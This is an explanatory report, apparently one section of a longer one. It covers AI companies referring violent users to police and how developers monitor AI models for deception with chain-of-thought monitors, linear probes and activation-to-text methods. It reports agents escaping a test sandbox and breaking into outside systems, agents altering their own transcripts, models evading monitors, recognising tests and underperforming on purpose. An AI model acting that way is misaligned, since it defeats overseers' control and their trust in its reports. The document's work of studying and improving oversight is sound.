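OpenAI reported more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. It gave no breakdown of them (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits*, 2026) and no baseline for comparison (Rijo, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, 2026). The total does not show how many of these users were planning violence, how many harmless conversations staff had to read to find them, or how many dangerous users the system missed. OpenAI's description of its process gives no error rates either. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late*,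 an article about that description, criticises OpenAI for sharing too little detail about its detection system.

*챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026), a Korean news report, describes a murder plan that OpenAI reported to the FBI. In March 2026 a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. He had recorded her hobbies and the places she often went. He planned to wait for her in the car park of a sports facility, shoot her if she rejected him, and then kill himself. The FBI passed OpenAI's information to the local police. The man later pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation, with electronic monitoring for two of them.

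He had named a victim, a place, a method and a deadline, which is much better evidence than any bodily signal could provide. But his guilty plea is still a proxy outcome, because it doesn't show whether he would have carried out the plan. He had told ChatGPT that he had bought a rifle, a handgun and a shotgun, but his lawyer later said he owned no guns. OpenAI may have saved the woman's life, and the police were right to investigate even if he would never have acted.

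Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has also reported users. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a Florida woman who faces a felony charge after telling Claude about her violent ideas. In another case, a user in San Francisco allegedly threatened the company's chief executive. According to *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026), the two reports came within six weeks of each other, and Anthropic had published no threshold for either.

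Companies could measure part of their systems' accuracy. Trained staff could read a random sample of conversations without knowing which ones the software had flagged, then count how often it missed a threat or flagged a harmless chat. This would test how consistently the software recognises threats (premise 4). It would not show which users would go on to attack someone, and staff would have to read private conversations that had raised no suspicion.

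### When to tell the police

In 2025 OpenAI flagged and banned the account of a person who later carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. It did not tell the police because it judged that the case did not meet its standard for referral. After the shooting, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the community. The oracore.dev opinion piece *Why OpenAI Must Stop Treating Violent Threats as a Threshold Test* argues that the company should report credible signs of violence sooner and on weaker evidence.

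The software worked in this case, and the mistake, if there was one, came afterwards. Whether OpenAI should lower its reporting threshold depends on how many other accounts looked equally worrying. If there were ten, it should clearly have reported them all, but if there were 100,000, the police could not have investigated them properly, and nearly all the visits would have been to people who were never going to attack anyone. OpenAI could help settle the argument by publishing the number.

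A company can also take milder steps than calling the police. OpenAI announced in October 2026 that ChatGPT would give less detail about past mass attacks, whatever the user's age or reason for asking. ChatGPT will also be able to end chats in which someone seems to be fixating on violence, and OpenAI may temporarily pause an account after several such chats, as Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) reports. Weaker evidence can justify these measures because they do less harm to innocent users. A historian might lose a useful source, but that is less serious than having armed officers come to her door. However, a dangerous user may move to another chatbot, where nobody knows what he wrote before.

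### Jokes, fiction and venting

Violent words can have innocent causes too, so premise 3 remains a problem for written evidence. A novelist may ask a chatbot how a killer would follow a woman to her gym and which gun he would carry. A man whose wife has just left him may write that he could kill her, and feel ashamed of it an hour later.

Even people who know someone can misjudge whether his violent words are serious. A man who killed nine people in a bar district in 2019 had performed in a band with sexually violent lyrics. The other members treated the lyrics as a joke, but he reportedly took them seriously. Software that read only the lyrics could not have distinguished him from his bandmates.

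Modern language models can often tell from context that a text is a story or a history essay. But an attacker can say he is writing a novel, and neither people nor the language models tested so far can reliably judge whether someone is lying. Investigators do better by checking facts outside the conversation, such as whether the woman exists, whether the user owns a gun, and whether he has been waiting outside her gym. A novelist will usually pass these checks much more easily than he could explain a racing pulse.

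Attackers can also avoid writing anything down. In the FBI study, 22 shooters had threatened or confronted their targets, but only three did so in writing or electronically. Silver and colleagues point out that written threats tend to bring more police and tighter security, which a person planning an attack does not want. One attacker in the Secret Service study had looked up whether anyone monitors Google searches. As more people learn that companies scan conversations, careful attackers will probably stop discussing their plans with chatbots. People who are joking or venting have less reason to be careful, so they may make up a growing share of the people flagged.

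Because real threats are rare, a company also has to scan a huge number of harmless chats to find a few dangerous ones. The harmless ones may be about people's marriages, illnesses or politics. The U.S. Secret Service notes that some of the behaviour it found among attackers is constitutionally protected, and that holding or expressing extreme beliefs is not a crime.

Scanning could discourage people from getting help. Someone frightened by their own violent thoughts may want to talk to a chatbot before telling a doctor or a friend. OpenAI's earlier rules, as *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* describes them, did not automatically refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy, but they gave no such assurance to users who had thoughts of hurting someone else.

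## Monitoring AI systems for deception and harmful intent

AI companies need to monitor their own models as well as the people who use them. Many models now work as agents, which write code, browse the web and run other software with little supervision. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at OpenAI, agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An agent that does something like this might also lie about it afterwards.

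Catching an AI system that is deceptive or intends harm is a screening problem, much like airport security. Most of what a model does is harmless, and a monitor has to pick out the few exceptions. But a developer can observe far more about a model than an airport officer can about a passenger.

### What a monitor can examine

The most direct evidence is what a model does, including the answers it gives, the commands it runs and the files it changes. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and a monitor can search this text, called a chain of thought, for signs of a plan. A third source of evidence is the model's internal activity. A language model converts words into long lists of numbers, called activations, and processes them through many layers before it produces its next word. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares activations to activity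 in a human brain, which is also hard to interpret.

The monitor is often another AI model. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) states that AI monitors are now the main oversight of agents that developers use internally, and that many developers build these monitors from their own models. The *Technical primer* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

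### Reading a model's written reasoning

A chain of thought can show a plan before the model acts on it. At its best, this evidence is more like a suspect's written plans than a physiological signal such as pulse. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, say that chains of thought offer a unique opportunity to look for "the intent to misbehave", but warn that this opportunity may not last.

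OpenAI says its reasoning monitor, which was not running at the time, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes this statement to argue for monitoring written reasoning. The statement is the company's own estimate, made after the event, and it does not show how many harmless agents the monitor would have flagged in the same week.

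The written record may also be unreliable. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated the incident and found that the agents had looked for ways to change their own transcripts because they believed a scorer would read them. About 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated contained successful alterations, all on a small scale. As far as Henry could tell from the published reports, nobody had examined the main model's internal activity.

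In December 2026 AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, gives some of the figures:

- **Reasoning without writing.** OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without any written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes.
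- **Control over what they write.** Recent models were better at leaving a specified subject out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.
- **Avoiding detection.** Researchers told models to escape from simulated isolated environments while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest environment, 45 percent of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without an alert, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models.

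These results show what models can do when told to, not how often they do it unprompted. The 45 percent figure excludes the 64 percent of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try. The researchers also tested a pre-release version without its usual safeguards. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

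OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. It found that models which are better at predicting text before any further training can also do more reasoning without writing it down. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful behaviour, can give it more control over what it writes. OpenAI calls its measures of these two abilities imperfect proxies for how easy a model is to monitor.

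In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) had forecast a decline of this kind, drawing on interviews with 25 experts. By December, some of the changes had come "faster than we anticipated", according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). If models stop writing down their plans, developers will have to rely more on monitoring the models' actions and internal activity.

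### How a linear probe works

A probe is a simple classifier that looks for a property, such as deception, in a model's activations. To train one, researchers need activations from honest and deceptive answers. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a common way to get them. Researchers tell a model to pretend to be an honest person, feed it a sentence such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth" as its own answer, and record its activations. Then they tell it to pretend to be a deceptive person and feed it the same sentence.

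The researchers leave out the last few words of each sentence when they collect the activations. The fragment "The blue whale is the" is not yet true or false, so the main difference between the two recordings is the instruction to be honest or deceptive. The researchers hope the probe will therefore learn to detect an intention to deceive instead of a false statement.

Each recording is a list of numbers, *x*. A statistical method called logistic regression finds a list of weights, *w*, and a constant, *b*, that best separate the deceptive recordings from the honest ones. The score of a new recording is

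score = *w* · *x* + *b* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the method. Suppose the weights are 2 and −1 and the constant is −1. An answer with activations of 1.5 and 0.5 scores 2 × 1.5 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and one with activations of 0.5 and 1 scores −1. The higher score means the probe rates the first answer as more deceptive. Geometrically, the weights *w* define a direction, and the score measures how far the activations lie along it.

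Logistic regression can convert a score of 1.5 into a probability of 82 percent, but that probability applies only when about half the conversations are deceptive, as in the training data. Deception may be very rare in real use, in which case the same score would mean a much lower probability that the model is deceiving anyone.

Developers can set the threshold using harmless data. For example, they can run the probe on 10,000 ordinary conversations and choose the score that only 100 exceed. The false positive rate is then about 1 percent for similar conversations. To measure sensitivity, they also need examples of real deception, which are much harder to find.

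Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues popularised this approach in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). They trained a probe on simple facts with contrasting instructions, then tested it in quite different situations, such as a model concealing insider trading or deliberately doing badly on a safety test. Natarajan and colleagues report that the probe's accuracy index exceeded 0.96 on tests like these. This is far above the polygraph's laboratory median of 0.86, and the probe's training included no examples of insider trading. But the probe sometimes flagged honest answers as deceptive, and *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) notes that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues stressed that such probes were not yet robust.

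### What happens with other kinds of lie

Natarajan and colleagues tested the same kind of probe on Google's Gemma 2 9B, a fairly small model, using ten datasets. Some of the datasets came from Goldowsky-Dill's work, and others came from Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection by Kretschmar and colleagues of honest and deceptive answers from AI assistants in six kinds of situation. Several came from MASK, a test of whether models stay truthful under pressure to lie.

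The researchers also trained probes with instructions about particular kinds of deception, such as concealment or lying under pressure. For each dataset, the table gives the accuracy index of the standard probe and of the best specialised probe.

| Test | Standard probe | Best specialised probe |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing game (Liars' Bench) | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Disinformation (MASK) | 0.842 | 0.901 |
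| Doubling down on a lie (MASK) | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Deliberate underperformance | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Lies about known facts (MASK) | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Average of all ten datasets | 0.689 | 0.797 |

The standard probe detected deception almost perfectly when the model was explicitly instructed to lie, but was close to chance when the model was deliberately underperforming. On lies about known facts, the probe's index was below 0.5, meaning it tended to give honest answers higher deception scores than dishonest ones.

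Specialised probes did better, but the last column overstates how well they would work in real use. The researchers picked the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results, but a developer would have to choose one before knowing how the model might deceive. When the researchers used separate examples to choose one probe for all ten datasets, the average was only 0.721. They conclude that developers should decide which kinds of deception worry them most and build probes for those.

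Probes trained and tested on the same dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. Lie detectors for people also do worse on unfamiliar datasets. DecepGPT, for example, lost half its advantage on one. One explanation is that different lies leave different traces. Another is that each probe has learned an accidental feature of its own dataset, such as the wording of the instructions.

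*Rift* (2026) shows how hard it can be to rule out the second explanation. A probe trained on lies about one subject, such as geography, also detected lies about science and history with a perfect index of 1.0. But each subject had only 12 facts, and the lies about all three followed the same template. The paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognise the template.

Probes can also raise false alarms, just as traveller screening can mistake an innocent person's fear for hostile intent. Natarajan and colleagues cite research in which probes often flagged fiction and role-play as deceptive. A novelist who asks a chatbot to write a dishonest character could trigger such a probe repeatedly.

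### When is a model really deceiving?

Researchers cannot score a probe without knowing which of the model's answers were deceptive. Lie-detection datasets for people also have doubtful labels, but people at least have fairly stable beliefs. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that for models, this labelling problem is the main obstacle to progress.

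The three researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, are interested in strategic deception, where a system tries to create a false belief in order to achieve something. They compare it with simpler kinds. A stick insect deceives birds without doing anything. A dog that only wants to play in the garden may whine at the door as if it needed to relieve itself, either because it understands what its owner will think or because whining has worked before. One test is whether the dog gives up when its owner is obviously sceptical. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may have learned a reflex, without aiming to make Alice believe anything.

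Role-play makes labelling even harder. In one MASK test, the model plays a secret service agent who must tell the US president whether there has been a breach at a secure facility. Gemini 2.5 Pro falsely assured him that everything was safe, which counts as dishonest under the test's rules. But its answer included stage directions, such as "my posture ramrod straight". It seems to have treated the task as creative writing, and writing a false statement for a fictional character isn't lying.

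An instruction may change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, it kept to this identity under questioning and was very difficult to talk out of it. They think the instruction had probably changed its belief about itself, which would make its false answers honest. With the less plausible MASK roles, it almost always returned to its real identity when asked to stop role-playing.

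In another case, a user told the model Gemma 3 that a correct answer to a biology question would help him build a weapon. Gemma gave a wrong answer, but then often explained that it had done so to hinder him, which a determined liar would not have done.

A probe trained on role-play might well detect strategic deception. Smith and colleagues accept that it could, but argue that nobody can confirm this without clear examples of strategic deception to test it on. FAST's developers had the same difficulty, because their volunteers were only acting as if they had hostile intent.

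### The strongest probe results so far

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, avoid part of this problem by aiming at something narrower. Their probes look for "knowing falsehoods", statements that a model makes although it believes they are false. They accept any of three kinds of evidence about what a model believes:

1. The conversation itself contains clear evidence, such as a test result that the model then misreports.
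2. The model gives a different answer when researchers remove some pressure or incentive to lie.
3. Researchers know that its training instilled the belief.

The researchers assembled 163,016 examples, nearly all of the first kind, and trained larger probes that combine activations from many words and layers. They then tested the probes on agents that had a legitimate task and, in some runs, were also told to carry out a hidden side task.

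After each of an agent's actions, the researchers inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They filled in the answer "No", recorded the probe's score, and compared it with the score for "Yes". Only the answer differed between the two scores; the question and everything before it were the same. A polygraph examiner, by contrast, has to compare reactions to different questions, one of which may frighten an innocent person more.

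The best probes reached accuracy indexes of 0.987 and 0.980 on two sets of agent tasks, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best AI monitors that read only the agents' actions. The difference is small, but probes cost far less to run. The comparison excluded monitors that read the agents' reasoning. It also excluded some of the strongest commercial models because they blocked too many requests.

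A second experiment is closer to detecting a hidden aim. The researchers used two models that both denied having a particular goal. One had been trained to have it, so its denial was a lie, while the other was telling the truth. Nothing in the text of the denials could distinguish the two models. Using their activations, the probe reached an index of 0.995, catching 94 percent of the lies and wrongly flagging 3 percent of the honest denials. At those rates, a flag multiplies the odds of a lie by about 31, compared with about 3.5 for the polygraph in the median laboratory study. Cooney and colleagues had earlier found probes ineffective in the same setting, so the larger probes and training set seem to have made a real difference.

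The results do not answer all of Smith and colleagues' objections. The agents had instructions to pursue the side tasks, so the probes may have detected obedience to a secret instruction, and a model that formed its own plan might differ internally. Better evidence on this point comes from widely used models that give false answers on politically sensitive subjects under pressure. The probes detected these lies too, although the researchers had not trained the models to tell them. But a probe for falsehoods is not designed to catch a model that misleads people with true statements.

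The choice of question also mattered. In the second set of agent tasks, where the runs were long, general questions caused false positives, so the researchers asked whether the agent had acted "towards a hidden side task". They could choose this question because they knew there were side tasks. A developer who does not know what a model might be hiding has to ask about misconduct in general, like a polygraph examiner screening employees.

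A probe that is accurate on single actions can still raise many false alarms over a long task. If it wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless actions and its errors are independent, an honest agent that takes 100 actions has a 63 percent chance of being flagged at least once. Developers could reduce false alarms by waiting for several flags before they respond, but they might then respond too late.

### Translating internal activity into text

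A probe tests for one property that researchers chose in advance. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a more open-ended method developed at Anthropic. One copy of a model turns activations into a written description, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activations.

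The team used this method to check Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where the model seemed to recognise a test without mentioning it. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* (Dubach, 2026) reports that the descriptions referred to a test in 26 percent of problems from a standard coding benchmark, but in less than 1 percent of real conversations. This matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would.

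Investigators also used the method in an exercise to try to work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. They succeeded four to five times as often as with other methods, but still in only 12 to 15 percent of attempts.

The descriptions can contain false claims even when the reconstruction is accurate, so Dubach advises checking repeated themes by other means. The training also began with text that another model had generated as a guess at what a model's thoughts might sound like. A fluent sentence such as "I should hide this" may therefore persuade an investigator more than it should.

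Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that by December 2026 such tools formed the basis of monitors Anthropic ran on models in use, but were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. His team has moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely and towards safety work that could be useful within about 18 months. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve much harder problems than earlier Claude models without writing down its reasoning. AISI finds that other monitoring methods cannot yet fully replace reading a model's written reasoning.

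### What "intent" means in a model

It is less obvious what intent means for a model than for a person, and each type of monitor assumes a different answer.

A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning treats intent as a stated plan. This is the easiest meaning of intent to check, since anyone can read the sentence "I will delete the log so that nobody notices". But a model can act without writing down a plan, and it can write a villain's plan for a story with no inclination to carry it out.

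Researchers use probes to look for patterns in a model's activations that represent a goal or the falsity of a statement. Such a pattern might reveal a plan that the model never wrote down. However, a system can behave as if it had a plan without having any such pattern. Smith and colleagues give the example of a chess program that often plays a particular kind of attack. The program may choose each move through a fresh search of the possibilities, without representing that kind of attack anywhere.

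They favour a view associated with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that a system has a belief or goal to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by assuming that it does. On this view, intent is a stable pattern of behaviour. If an agent tells its supervisor that a failed test passed, researchers can look for such a pattern by rerunning the situation with small changes. An intention to deceive is a good explanation if the agent tells the truth whenever the supervisor has already seen the result, and finds another way to hide the failure when the first one doesn't work. If it reports success regardless of what the supervisor knows, it may just have learned to end its reports that way.

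This last meaning is the most useful for safety because it concerns what the model will do in other situations. The first two, a written plan and an internal pattern, are worth detecting if they help to predict that behaviour. But stable patterns are hard to establish in models, because their beliefs and apparent goals change with the instructions they receive, and a pattern that researchers find in tests may not hold elsewhere.

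A model can also do harm without hostile intent in any of these senses. In 2026 Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these and a similar incident at AISI to poor operational security, motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. On this account the models were trying to finish an assignment, so a monitor that looked only for malice or lies might have missed the incidents. Developers therefore need to check what an agent does, whatever it intends.

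### How the five premises apply to models

The argument that screening can usefully flag hostile intent depends on the same five premises for an AI model as for a traveller, but some of those premises have much better support for models.

| Premise | Travellers | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Intent produces a distinctive inner state | Nobody has shown this | Shown for some kinds of lie, but different lies may have different states |
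| 2. The state produces a sign | Calm attackers may show none | Developers can record the activations directly |
| 3. Other causes seldom produce the sign | Fear, illness and lateness often do | Fiction, role-play and instructed lies can |
| 4. Instruments read the sign consistently | Officers and interpreters disagree | Good for one model, but a new version may need a new probe |
| 5. The flag is accurate enough | Unknown for real attackers | High in some tests, unknown for spontaneous deception |

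Screening travellers and monitoring AI models differ most on premise 2. A pulse is a distant side effect of a traveller's plans, whereas activations are part of the process that produces a model's answer. If a plan affects the answer, it must affect the activations somewhere, although the probe may not measure the right pattern. A hidden aim irrelevant to the current task may leave no trace, but asking the model about it, as Hollinsworth and colleagues did, might make it detectable.

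Ground truth is also easier to obtain for AI systems than for people. Researchers can train a model to have a hidden aim and then test whether another team's monitor finds it, but they can't give a volunteer a sincere wish to blow up an aircraft. Smith and colleagues caution that the training may produce only a reflex, so researchers have to check that the model really pursues the aim. Even so, such experiments test premise 1 more directly than anything available for people.

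Researchers can also run thousands of copies of a model from the same starting point, changing one detail each time, and can question one copy without alerting the others. A human suspect remembers the first interview, so officers can't repeat it with only one detail changed, such as the uniform they wear.

Other differences make models harder to monitor. A company may replace a model within months, and a probe fitted to the old version's activations may not work on the new one. Models may also recognise tests, as the results for Claude Opus 4.6 suggest, so a monitor's record in testing may not match its record in use. People suspect tests too, but few have read as much about test design as models have been trained on.

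Training creates a problem with no close human parallel. If developers reward a model for activations or reasoning that look harmless to a monitor, the model may learn to look harmless without changing its behaviour. Dubach raises this worry about the translated descriptions. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite several cases in which developers unintentionally put such pressure on a model's written reasoning. A monitor is therefore more trustworthy if its developers keep its verdicts out of training, or keep a separate monitor only for testing.

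### Ten deceptive cases in a million

Suppose ten of every million conversations involve real deception, and a probe catches 95 percent of them with a false positive rate of 1 percent. That performance is better than what *Telling FIBS* reports for hidden goals.

| | Deceptive | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 or 10 | about 10,000 | about 10,010 |
| Not flagged | 0 or 1 | about 990,000 | about 990,000 |
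| Total | 10 | 999,990 | 1,000,000 |

By Bayes' rule, a flag multiplies the odds of deception by 95, but the monitor still flags about 1,050 harmless conversations for each deceptive one it flags. The base rate is an assumption, because nobody knows how often models in real use strategically deceive people. The rate could be much higher for agents with powerful tools than for a chatbot that helps with recipes.

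If staff spent ten minutes on each flagged conversation, they would need almost 1,700 hours. If a second automated check kept 90 percent of the deceptive cases and cleared 99 percent of the harmless ones, about 100 false flags would remain alongside eight or nine true ones. Roughly one flag in 13 would be correct, and staff could read them all in about 18 hours.

Developers could probably build such a check, because they usually have a complete record of what an agent did. If the agent claims that a test passed, the second monitor can look up the result or run the test again. It can also rerun the agent from the moment before the flag and see whether it does the same thing when it has no reason to lie. An airport officer can open a traveller's bag, but has no record of the traveller's plans and cannot replay the encounter. A false alarm might also delay a harmless agent by only a minute,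 whereas it can make a harmless traveller miss a flight. Users could still lose some privacy, since people read their conversations in the final stage.

Another probe trained on the same examples would be a poor second check, because it would probably flag the same novelists. Developers should measure the second check's error rates on conversations that the first has flagged, because these are likely to be harder to judge than ordinary ones.

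A monitor's errors can also repeat across copies of a model. A hidden aim that arises in training is present in every copy, whereas a spy is one person among thousands of employees. This gives the monitor many chances to detect the aim, and one confirmed case is a reason to investigate all the copies. However, if the probe cannot recognise that kind of deception, it may miss it in every conversation.

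Monitors that developers build from their own models could have a similar weakness, since they may share the faults of the agents they watch. monika_j and Hobbhahn propose having independent evaluators work inside AI companies to test whether monitors cover every internal use of agents, whether they would detect an agent that had gone rogue, and whether the monitors can be trusted. Coverage can lapse, as it did at OpenAI in July 2026, when the reasoning monitor was switched off.
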